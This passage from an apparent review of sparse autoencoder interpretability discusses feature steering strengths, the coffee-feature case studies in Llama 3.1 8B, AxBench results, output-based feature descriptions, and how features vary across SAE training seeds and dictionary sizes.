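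The main practical difficulty is choosing a strength. If it is too low, nothing changes, and if it is too high, the model repeats itself or writes nonsense. An entry doesn't list the right strength, and published figures are hard to compare because researchers use different units. Templeton and colleagues set a feature to a multiple of the highest activation they had recorded for it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov add a multiple of the strongest activation that any feature has on the prompt. According to the appendix of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) add the feature's direction multiplied by a coefficient, but their main text describes multiplying the feature's existing output, which would do nothing to an inactive feature. Suppose a feature's direction has length 1, its highest recorded activation is 20, and the strongest feature on the prompt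 is at 50. A strength of 10 then sets the activation to 200 under the first convention, adds 500 under the second and adds 10 under the third.

Tests of general ability don't settle the question either. Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic steered a model with 29 features in 2024 and found that strengths from −5 to 5 barely lowered its score on a standard knowledge test, according to Ronge and colleagues. Ronge and colleagues object that the score would also barely drop if the features had almost no effect on the model.

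### The interventions on Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known evidence that an entry can reveal what a feature controls comes from Templeton and colleagues (2024). When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. When they set the transit infrastructure feature to 5 times its maximum, the model changed its directions to a grocery store down the street from walking there to walking across a bridge. The researchers had interpreted both features from their activations alone, and they intervened on prompts where the features were inactive, so the results were a real test of those interpretations.

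The interventions on computer code are more convincing because they produced specific changes in the model's behaviour. The code error feature fired on the misspelled variable "rihgt". When the team set it to 3 times its maximum on a program without a mistake, the model wrote an error message. When they set it to −5 times its maximum on a program with the mistake, the model gave the result a correct program would have produced. With an extra input prompt at the end of the text, the model rewrote the function without the mistake, though Templeton and colleagues say this depended on the details of the prompt.

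They also tested a feature that fires on functions that add numbers. They prompted the model for the result of a function that multiplied 1 by 2, with the feature set to 5 times its maximum. The model output 3, with the explanation that the function returned the sum of its inputs. Merely making the model produce text about addition would not have led to this answer.

These cases show that an interpretation based on activations can correctly predict an effect, but not how often it does, because the team selected the features and several of the strengths were far above any activation it had recorded.

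### Many features for coffee

Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce these results with public tools and then looked for cases where they fail. They used Llama 3.1 8B and a set of SAEs with 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers. A language model had written the feature descriptions. Most of the study concerns the more than 150 features whose descriptions mentioned coffee.

The team's first example worked well. Feature 9463 in layer 18, "mentions of coffee and related terms", fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, although it missed a few such as "portafilter" and "ristretto". Its activation rose steadily across four groups of sentences, the first unrelated to coffee and the last clearly about it. Given the words "My favorite drink is", the model wrote about margaritas and mojitos without steering, and about coffee with a steering coefficient of 2. With a coefficient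 of −2, it no longer named coffee when asked which part of a Swedish breakfast grows mainly in Brazil.

Other descriptions were much less reliable guides to when a feature fires. In layer 27, the feature described as "words related to coffee" fired on only two of the team's coffee terms, "frappuccino" and "arabica". Two other features in that layer, described as "sentences that discuss coffee experiences and related cultural practices" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance", both fired on "arabica", "robusta" and "roastery", but only the first fired on "espresso", "latte" and "cappuccino".

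Three features in different layers had the same description, "references to coffee". Those in layers 6 and 19 fired on and around coffee terms in a test passage, but the one in layer 29 didn't. It responds to the token "coff", which begins "coffeeshop" and "coffin". Llama doesn't use that token for "coffee", which has a token of its own. Applying a coefficient of −20 to the layer 29 feature made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral.

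The next table summarises how the model continued "My favorite drink is" when the researchers steered with each of the three.

| Coefficient | Layer 6 | Layer 19 | Layer 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cocktails | Cocktails | Cocktails |
| 2 | Cocktails, then coffee | Cocktails | Cocktails |
| 5 | "Coffee" over and over | Coffee | Cocktails |
| 10 | Broken list of coffee words | Coffee | Coffee |
| 20 | Broken list of coffee words | A cup of "black", with cream | Coffee |
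| 30 | Fragments of words | "Shop", "grounds", "beans" | Coffee, repetitively |
| 50 | Nonsense | "Beans", "grounds", "break" | Coffee, then nonsense |

Ronge and colleagues see a serious problem for interpretation when features share a description but behave differently. For steering, however, these three are more alike than they seem. Each takes the model from cocktails to coffee to nonsense, and they differ mainly in the strength required. Ronge and colleagues also found that activations grow in deeper layers, so the same coefficient is probably a much larger change in layer 6 than in layer 29. The description of the "coff" feature is wrong about when it fires but matches its effect on this prompt, perhaps because "coffee" is the most likely drink to begin with those letters.

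The five coffee features in layer 18 are a better comparison because their scales are more similar. The researchers wrote ten terms to match each description, such as "Latte art" for café culture, and measured how strongly every feature fired on every set. If the descriptions separated the features well, each feature would fire more strongly than the other four on its own terms, but only two did. The test used terms without context, though, which put one feature at a disadvantage. The feature described as "References to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" fires after phrases like "cup of" and "drank", even when the next word is "poison", but not on the word "coffee" alone.

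Steering with these five features gave the following continuations of the same prompt. At a coefficient of 1, the cocktails remained in the continuations for all five features.

| Description (feature) | Coefficient 2 | Coefficient 5 | Coefficient 10 | Coefficient 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References to drinks, particularly wine and coffee (7546) | Cocktails | Cold water | Wine and beer | Wine and water, barely coherent |
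| Mentions of coffee and related terms (9463) | Coffee | Coffee | Coffee | Broken text with "beans" and "break" |
| References to coffee and coffee-related experiences (15276) | Coffee | Coffee | Coffee | Coffee |
| References to cafés and coffee culture (17350) | Coffee | Coffee | Coffee | Coffee, then a café |
| References to coffee and its cultural significance (28590) | Cocktails | Coffee, then tea | A "dark roast", then tea | Initials and grades of tea |

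Here the differences are in subject as well as strength. The feature for wine and coffee never produced coffee at these coefficients before the text began to lose coherence, and the one for coffee's cultural significance moved the text towards tea. Nobody could have predicted either result from the descriptions.

Some features unrelated to coffee steered the model as their descriptions suggested. One for regret turned a cheerful story about summer into a gloomy one, and one for lists made the model explain photosynthesis as a labelled list. Other features had effects that didn't match their descriptions. At coefficients of 2, 5 and 10, a feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird. A tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2.

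The entries fail in different ways. A feature described as "the word 'Morocco'" also fired on words such as "morals" and "morsel". With a coefficient of 10, it changed a North African country from Algeria to Morocco, and with 15, it filled an account of someone's day with the word "morning". Its inputs and effects agree quite well, so a better description would fix the entry. The same is true of a feature described as "exposure to hazards or influential experiences", which also fired on exposure in photography and, at −10, removed the word "exposure" from a text about cameras. The pigeon feature's entry is harder to fix because the feature fires on "Racing Pigeon" but doesn't make the model write about pigeons, so no description of its inputs alone would predict its effect.

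The study is a collection of examples, and most of the steering results rest on one continuation of about 70 tokens. Two of its tables give different unsteered continuations of "My favorite drink is", although the researchers fixed the random seed. A change from baseball to soccer at the weakest steering strength could therefore be an accident of sampling. Negative steering was also erratic in one test. The unsteered model included coffee in an ideal breakfast, and with feature 28590 the coffee disappeared at −1, came back at −2 and disappeared again at −5. The study is good evidence that misleading entries are easy to find, but it doesn't show what share of a catalogue they make up.

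### AxBench

In a larger test, *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) took 500 Neuronpedia descriptions for each of four dictionaries, two for Gemma 2 2B and two for Gemma 2 9B. They tried to make the model include each described concept in its answers to ordinary requests, using the SAE feature and several other methods.

A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

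score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

If any of the three ratings is 0, the score is 0. An answer rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. The researchers tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best one on half of the requests and measured the score on the other half.

They also tested how well each method recognised texts containing the concept, measured by AUC. The table gives averages over the four dictionaries.

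| Method | Recognition (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with that description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best recognises the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting adds a written instruction to the request. Difference in means steers with the average activation on texts that contain the concept minus the average on texts that don't. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction both to detect the concept and to make suitable answers more likely. LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of extra weights, scored 0.615 for steering.

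An answer that gets at least 1 on all three measures has an overall score of at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at most about one answer in six included the concept, followed the request and was fluent, even at the best strength. Part of the failure is due to the descriptions. Wu and colleagues point out that Neuronpedia's tend to name particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. This limits what an entry reveals, because a reader of the catalogue would rely on the description to choose a feature.

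Wrong descriptions can't fully explain the poor steering. The features in the fifth row of the table were chosen from labelled texts, without any description. They recognised the concept far better (0.917 against 0.695) but steered no better. The linear probe was nearly the best method for recognition and one of the worst for steering. So a direction can track a concept very accurately in the text a model reads and still be of little use for making the model produce that concept.

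Ronge and colleagues note that, in the work on Claude 3 Sonnet, the measured effect of ablating a feature correlated much more weakly with the feature's activation than with the estimate from gradients and decoder directions. A feature that is among the most active on a text may therefore have little influence on what the model writes next.

### What the promoted tokens predict

Of everything in a standard entry, the list of promoted tokens is the most direct evidence about effects. Arad and colleagues compute it as

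ℓ(dᵢ) = Wᵀ LN(dᵢ)

where W is the matrix that turns the model's final activation vector into a score for every possible token, and LN is the rescaling that the model applies just before this step. They keep the 20 tokens with the highest scores.

The list covers only the feature's direct path to the output. If someone adds α dᵢ to the residual stream, the vector at the end of the model is really

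x_final + α dᵢ + Δ

where Δ is the total change in what the later layers contribute. A feature that comes after the last layer has Δ = 0. For one in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B, Δ includes the reactions of 17 more layers, which can cancel the direct effect or turn it into something else. This is the main reason why the list predicts effects better for late layers.

The formula also explains why the model repeats the promoted tokens at extreme strengths. As α grows, α dᵢ outweighs everything else in the final vector, unless the later layers counteract it. LN then returns nearly the same result as for dᵢ alone, so the model's scores match the list. In Arad and colleagues' example from layer 22, the list consists of forms of "hair". At a suitable strength, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess, but at a higher strength it wrote only "hair hair hair".

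In an early layer, a clear list of promoted words can be misleading. Feature 9508 in layer 8 promotes forms of "primary", but steering with it at a moderate strength didn't produce the word. At a high strength, the model wrote "school" over and over. Raising this feature seems to make the model treat the previous word as "primary", and later layers then predict what usually follows it.

The broken text in the coffee study looks similar. At high coefficients, features from layers 18 and 19 produced "beans", "grounds", "break", "shop" and "house", all words that come after "coffee". Ronge and colleagues don't offer this explanation, but it would account for text that is related to coffee but makes no sense as an answer to the prompt.

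### Choosing features by their effects

Arad and colleagues gave each feature an input score and an output score to separate the two kinds. The input score is the share of a feature's top-activating tokens that are also among its 20 promoted tokens. If a feature promotes "primary" and fires most strongly on it in 16 of 20 sentences, and on words it doesn't promote in the other four, the score is 16/20 = 0.8.

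For the output score, they steer the model on the neutral words "In my experience," and find the promoted token that now ranks highest among all possible next tokens. With rank r, probability p and a vocabulary of V tokens, they calculate

P = (1 − r/V) p

The output score is P with steering minus P without it. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so a rank of 100 would reduce P by only 0.04%, and the score nearly equals the increase in that token's probability. Computing the score takes a single run of the model per feature and no examples of the concept.

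Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, input scores were high and output scores were near zero. In the last third this was reversed, and in between both were low. Few features scored high on both. Those that did often produced a word that accompanies the main promoted token, such as "lenses" for a feature whose list begins with forms of "contact".

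They then counted the promoted tokens in 20-token texts from the steered models. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Selecting the same number of features at random did not raise the average. Selecting features only from later layers raised it only to about 0.8, so the output score adds information beyond the layer number. But the output score and the measure of success use the same list of 20 tokens, so some agreement between them is inevitable.

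Their rerun of AxBench on Gemma 2 9B is a fairer test, because a language model judged whether the answers included the described concept. Without selection, SAE features scored 0.293 in layer 20 and 0.387 in layer 31. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised these scores to 0.546 and 0.470.

Selecting features raised the score by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31, compared with Arad and colleagues' own unselected features. The nearly threefold improvement they describe is relative to the lower scores that Wu and colleagues had published. In layer 20, the SAE score was 90.7% of LoRA's and 87% of ReFT-r1's. Arad and colleagues report the 90.7% as the ratio to the best method, although ReFT-r1 scored higher than LoRA. Prompting scored far higher than SAEs, at about 1.07 in both layers.

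The comparison with other methods is also uneven, because selection removes the concepts whose features steer badly, while the published averages for LoRA and ReFT-r1 cover all 500 concepts. Those methods might do better on the remaining concepts too. The rerun shows that a quick test of a feature's effects can help a user avoid many poor choices, but the test doesn't provide a working feature for the concepts it removes.

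Ronge and colleagues reached a different conclusion about layers. They found that steering worked best in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and had little effect in late layers. Differences in how the two groups scaled their steering may explain much of the disagreement. Ronge and colleagues used fixed coefficients, which make a relatively small change where activations are large, whereas Arad and colleagues scaled theirs to the strongest feature on the prompt. The "coff" feature in layer 29 had no effect at a coefficient of 5, but produced readable text about coffee at coefficients from 10 to 30.

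*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also advises against choosing features by activation alone. It found that the common practice of ranking features by how closely their activations follow a behaviour, then steering with the top few, missed the best features across several methods and tasks. Features with directions close to that of a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well, which suggests also steering with the other fragments of a split feature. If this holds more widely, an entry's list of nearest directions could help with steering as well as interpretation.

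### Describing a feature by its effects

EleutherAI's *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced intervention scoring, which tests a feature's description on the steered model's output. A language model reads text written with and without the intervention, and the description scores highly if the model assigns it a much higher probability given the steered text. According to Arad and colleagues, the same paper found that descriptions based on activations have, on average, a weak negative correlation with features' causal roles. A good detection or fuzzing score is therefore no reason to expect a feature to steer well.

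Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether evidence from outputs leads to better descriptions. They had GPT-4o mini write descriptions in two new ways:

- From the 50 most promoted and 50 most suppressed tokens, which takes one matrix multiplication per feature.
- From the 20 tokens whose scores rose most and the 20 whose scores fell most when they raised the feature on 32 short random texts. This method includes the effects of later layers.

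They compared these with ordinary descriptions based on top examples, mostly taken from Neuronpedia. The features came from four models, with 40 per layer from each SAE.

The researchers tested each description in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the researchers steered the model with the feature and, separately, with each of two random features. A judge saw the three resulting sets of texts and had to pick the one that matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time. To make the steering comparable, the researchers adjusted its strength for each feature until it changed the model's next-token probabilities by a set amount.

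Descriptions from top examples generally did best on the input test, and the two new kinds did best on the output test, with gaps of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. On the output test for SAE features from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the judge was right 49% of the time with descriptions from top examples, 57% with those from promoted tokens and 55% with those from measured changes. Top examples therefore help somewhat in predicting effects, but promoted tokens alone help more. Measured changes took more computation than promoted tokens and had no clear benefit for these features.

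Combining the sources worked best, beating the best single source by 6 to 10 points on both tests on Gemma 2 2B. Giving the explainer all the raw evidence worked, and so did placing the separate descriptions side by side. Asking a language model to merge them into one summary did worse. A catalogue could print one description for a feature's inputs and another for its effects, which would suit the business and war feature much better than a single phrase.

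EleutherAI did not improve its scores by using promoted tokens, but this doesn't contradict these results, because those scores could not have shown whether a description of a feature's effects had improved.

The output test is fairly lenient because the two alternatives are random features, which even a vague description may be enough to rule out. Using the feature's nearest neighbours as the alternatives would show whether a description can distinguish similar features, such as two of the coffee features in layer 18.

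Promoted tokens are most valuable when an entry has no top examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output-based descriptions to look for texts that might activate supposedly dead features of Gemma 2, and found inputs for some that had never fired before.

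## Does the catalogue describe the model or the dictionary that was trained on it?

An entry can describe its feature correctly even if the feature depends as much on the SAE's training as on the model. Training starts from random weights set by an arbitrary number called the seed. Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary, how many features may fire at once and how much text to train on. When they change one of these and retrain, some features come back almost unchanged and others have no recognisable counterpart.

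### Same model, same data, new seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed. Both were TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features on each token, and each had 32,768 features.

The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, since swapping features 5 and 500, along with their encoder and decoder directions, leaves its output unchanged. Features in two such dictionaries therefore can't be matched by number. Paulo and Belrose instead used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature in one dictionary with its own partner in the other so that the average cosine similarity of the pairs is as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted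 a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Only 42% of the features were shared, and the figure was 30% for a dictionary of about 131,000 features trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B. The pairing algorithm made little difference, since matching each feature to its nearest neighbour gave almost the same share.

With seven more seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in another run, that share would be 0.58⁸, or about 1%, so features must differ greatly in how reliably they reappear. The unmatched share was still falling slowly at nine runs, but the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, which suggests that some features would stay unmatched however many dictionaries researchers trained.

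Many of the unmatched features, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, are easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.87. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary fired on short groups of characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. Features that appeared in more runs had better descriptions on average, but a good description is weak evidence that a feature would appear in another run.

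Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and as more features could fire at once, and it rose with longer training. The drop with dictionary size is a problem for catalogues, because their makers generally want large dictionaries. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed, so part of any resemblance between features in two Gemma Scope dictionaries may come from that common start.

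### Which features come back?

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured reliability feature by feature. They trained 96 TopK SAEs of 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2 and estimated the chance that feature i reappears as

p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / 95

where Xᵢ is the number of other dictionaries that contain a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to feature i's. The average was about 0.75, well above the shares Paulo and Belrose found, though the dictionaries were smaller and only the decoder directions had to match. Most features were near one end of the scale. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if p̂ᵢ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05.

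Descriptions of stable and unstable features differ. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the unstable group and 32.0% of the stable group. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from the description alone. An entry about a word fragment or a punctuation mark is therefore less likely to reappear after retraining than one about a grammatical construction or a topic.

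Unstable features also matter less to the rebuilt activations. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this difference, the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, or about 1.6 times as many firings by those averages. Removing the stable features still worsened the rebuilt activations and the model's next-token predictions far more.

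An unstable feature isn't necessarily noise, because two dictionaries can divide the same region of the activation space in different ways. Suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets are orthogonal and span the same three-dimensional space. But the highest cosine between directions from different sets is 2/3, so under the 0.7 rule no feature in one run matches a feature in the other.

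Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. They measured how many dimensions each set of features effectively uses, and found that the unstable features occupied 59% to 65% of the space and the stable ones about 80%. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one dictionary worked about as well on the others, so the region those directions occupy stays roughly the same from run to run, although the features in it change. But the region covers 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so knowing that an unstable entry lies in it reveals very little about what that entry means.

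Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found a similar link with frequency in two TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features for Pythia-160M. The table groups paired features by how often they fire.

| Firings per million tokens | Features | Average cosine with partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
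| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

If the same relationship held for Gemma 2 2B, its San Francisco feature, which fires 870 times per million tokens, would belong in the middle row. Paulo and Belrose found a less consistent relationship with frequency. Their most frequent features were shared by all nine dictionaries and their rarest by none, but many orphans fired more often than the average shared feature.

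### Consistency as a standard

Song and colleagues argue, largely on practical grounds, that researchers should report how closely a dictionary's features match those of a retrained copy, as they already report how accurately the dictionary reconstructs activations. If features change with the random seed, nobody can reuse one dictionary's descriptions in the next or replicate a finding about a particular feature. Agreement between runs matters even more when the training data is private, since outsiders then have few other ways to check an explanation.

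They propose a score for two dictionaries A and A′ of n features each:

PW-MCC = (1/n) max Σ |cos(aᵢ, a′ⱼ)|

The sum runs over pairs of features, one from each dictionary, and the maximum is over all ways of pairing them. A score of 1 means that the dictionaries are the same apart from the order, length and sign of their directions. Ignoring the sign can slightly overstate the similarity, because an SAE's activations are never negative, so features with opposite directions push the model in opposite ways.

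The best TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M scored 0.80, and Song and colleagues present this as a reply to Paulo and Belrose's pessimism. The two results are closer than they look. If three quarters of the pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest had 0.35, the average would be 0.80, but a quarter of the features would be orphans. Song and colleagues also used dictionaries half the size of Paulo and Belrose's and, for each kind of SAE, reported the training settings with the highest score.

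Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than ordinary ReLU SAEs, whereas Paulo and Belrose found the opposite on GPT-2, even at equal sparsity. The two studies used different models and training settings, so the ranking may depend on those choices.

Song and colleagues give a theoretical reason to prefer TopK. If no two combinations of at most k features produce the same vector, and the SAE perfectly rebuilds a sufficiently varied set of examples, then the dictionary is unique apart from the order and scale of its features. But this guarantee requires k · C(F, k)² examples, where C(F, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the F features. Their toy case of 16 features with 3 active would require 940,800 examples, and they trained on 50,000. With 16,384 features and 64 active, the requirement exceeds 10³⁶⁰. Real SAEs also never rebuild activations perfectly, so the theorem shows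 that consistency is possible in principle but explains little about actual dictionaries.

In their experiments with artificial data, when the data contained 80 true features and the dictionary had 160, the learned features matched the true ones well (0.95 on the same scale), but two runs matched each other less well (0.77). When a dictionary has more features than it needs, several learned features can be acceptable versions of one true feature, and each run learns different ones. When there were 800 true features and the dictionary had only 80, both scores were low (0.75 and 0.60). A dictionary can therefore be inconsistent because it is too large or too small. With real text, a single dictionary may have both problems, with too many features for common subjects and too few for rare ones.

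More training data helps too. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations from Gemma 2 2B with SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. They used the same strict rule for shared features as Paulo and Belrose. BatchTopK, one of the two designs in the table, is a variant of TopK that limits the average number of active features per token instead of the number on each token.

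| Training tokens | Shared features, BatchTopK | Shared features, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The rebuilt vectors were almost as good with 25 to 50 million tokens as with 500 million. Scores for descriptions were sometimes better with less data. A catalogue's maker could not have told from any of the usual measures that most of the features were still changing.

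The percentages may even overstate how well dictionaries trained from different random weights would match. Ghosh and colleagues print three matched pairs, and in two of them the feature has the same number in both dictionaries, which is very unlikely unless both runs started from the same random weights. The study also doesn't compare two full-size runs with different seeds, so we can't tell from it how much of the remaining gap more data would close.

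A more direct method is to train several dictionaries and keep the features that recur across them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE, and most of its features were stable. Some features became less stable during that training, which suggests that directions found in only one run can still help with reconstruction.

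Song and colleagues accept that a feature from a single run can be good enough for exploration, but they reasonably want evidence of stability for stronger claims, such as that a feature causes a behaviour or that a model is safe. For a catalogue, each feature's reappearance rate would be more useful than one score for the whole dictionary, because readers usually want to know about a particular entry.

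### Does a larger dictionary get closer to the right features?

Even if dictionaries trained from different seeds agreed perfectly, the catalogue could still depend on the chosen dictionary size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs approach a canonical set of features as they grow. They call a set canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that none of its features can be split into smaller ones.

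Stitching tests whether a dictionary is complete by moving features into it from a larger one. If adding a feature makes the reconstructed vectors more accurate, the feature must carry information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it makes them less accurate, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Such a feature can instead replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary.

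Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers sorted the larger dictionary's features by their highest cosine with any decoder direction in the smaller one. In GPT-2 small, features below 0.7 usually improved the result, and the researchers counted them as new. They counted features above 0.7 as versions of old ones. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary were missing from a dictionary of 768, including the "make sure" feature described earlier. On texts where that feature fired, the smaller SAE's error was 22% higher than on other texts, while the larger SAE's was 13% higher.

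The researchers then turned one dictionary into the next size up by adding the new features and swapping the old ones in groups, and repeated this from 768 features up to 12,288. Both changes made the rebuilt vectors more accurate on average, so a catalogue based on a small dictionary leaves some things out altogether. The line between new and old features depends on the chosen cutoff, though. The researchers set it at 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B, so a feature with a cosine of 0.5 would count as a version of an old feature in that model but as new in the other.

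To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a dictionary of 49,152 features. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four to represent each direction. It split the Einstein feature into science, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. As with absorption, a sparsity penalty encourages such compounds, because one "blue square" feature can fire in place of a colour feature and a shape feature.

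Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature from five candidates 73% of the time, so the parts are usually meaningful. But they accounted for only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and whatever is specific to Einstein may well lie in the other 45%. A feature can also be a compound in this geometrical sense and still be a useful unit, if later layers respond differently to the combination than to its parts.

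The replies to Leask and colleagues answer different parts of their argument. On uniqueness, Song and colleagues show that runs of the same size can agree fairly well, but this doesn't address the effect of size. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's experiments with word beginnings suggest that compound features result partly from too strict a limit on active features, so a looser limit might restore the simpler parts. Neither reply produces a complete list of atomic features. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether one exists, and they studied only two small models and no very large dictionaries. They recommend trying several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, likewise advises researchers to treat SAE features as one valid approximation among several and to report how stable they are across seeds.

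### Matching features by what they fire on

All of these comparisons rely on directions, so they can fail to match features that fire on the same texts but have different directions. The two cat features in the earlier pet example, with directions c and c − p, fired on the same texts, but their cosine is 0.71, barely enough to count as shared. If the second direction subtracted slightly more of the pet direction p, both features would be orphans.

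In May 2026, Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, proposed comparing features by the tokens on which they fire most strongly. The method works in three steps:

1. Take a feature's top K tokens and divide each activation by their sum, which gives weights that add up to 1.
2. Represent each token by the model's activation vector for it, using the same layer for both features.
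3. Find the cheapest way to turn one feature's weights into the other's, where moving weight between two tokens costs more the further apart their vectors are.

To find the distance between two features, multiply each weight moved from one feature's tokens to the other's by the distance it moves, and take the smallest possible total. Suppose feature A has weights 0.75 and 0.25 on two tokens, and feature B has 0.5 and 0.5 on two others. Each of A's tokens is 0.1 from its counterpart among B's and 0.9 from the other token. The best plan moves 0.5 and 0.25 between counterparts and the remaining 0.25 across the longer distance, so the features are 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.225 = 0.30 apart.

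Multiplying all of a feature's activations by a constant doesn't change its weights, so differences of scale between dictionaries don't matter. Two features can match without sharing any tokens if the model represents their tokens similarly. Cao and colleagues prove that the method picks the right match if the best candidate is closer than the second-best by more than twice the error in the estimated distances.

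They designed the method for tracing features from layer to layer, where decoder directions belong to different spaces, and report that it matched features more accurately than decoder directions or a language model did. It should suit retrained dictionaries even better, since both dictionaries would use the same layer. Applying it to Paulo and Belrose's orphans would show how many of them really lack a counterpart. But the method uses only the strongest activations, so it would treat two features as identical if they matched on those and differed on weaker ones. It might also pair a Monday feature with a Tuesday feature, because a model represents the two words similarly.

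### Features of a network that has learned nothing

A feature that returns in every run could still come from the text or the network's structure rather than from anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights to find out how much of a catalogue's apparent quality comes from these sources. Transformers are the networks behind nearly all current language models.

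The experiments used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some versions replaced every weight with a random number of similar size. Others kept the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input, and randomized the remaining weights, or used the model as it was before training. A further control gave a trained model a fresh random vector each time a token occurred, so repeated tokens had different vectors. For 100 features from each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions and then scored them by fuzzing.

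In the largest model, the description scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. So description scores can sometimes distinguish a trained model from a random one, but a high average score doesn't show that a dictionary's features come from anything the model learned.

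The descriptions of the random models' features can be accurate. A random network still turns the same word into similar vectors each time, so an SAE can easily learn a feature for that word, and a description such as "fires on the word 'table'" will predict the feature's activations very well. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activations spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models it was generally lower and didn't grow.

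The random-network control therefore undermines a common argument for SAEs, but it doesn't show that the features of trained models are meaningless. It matters more for some entries than for others. A random network could also yield a feature that fires on one word, so a good description of such a feature reveals little about the model. A random network is much less likely to yield something like the code error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which fired on several kinds of mistake in several programming languages. Steering that feature also changed what the model wrote, and a random network couldn't provide similar evidence because it has no sensible behaviour to change.

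*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead kept the trained model and randomized parts of the SAE. One baseline had fixed random decoder directions, and another had fixed random encoder directions. A third could adjust its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The paper compared these baselines with ordinary SAEs on several standard tests.

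| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Description score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising concepts with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one attribute without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |
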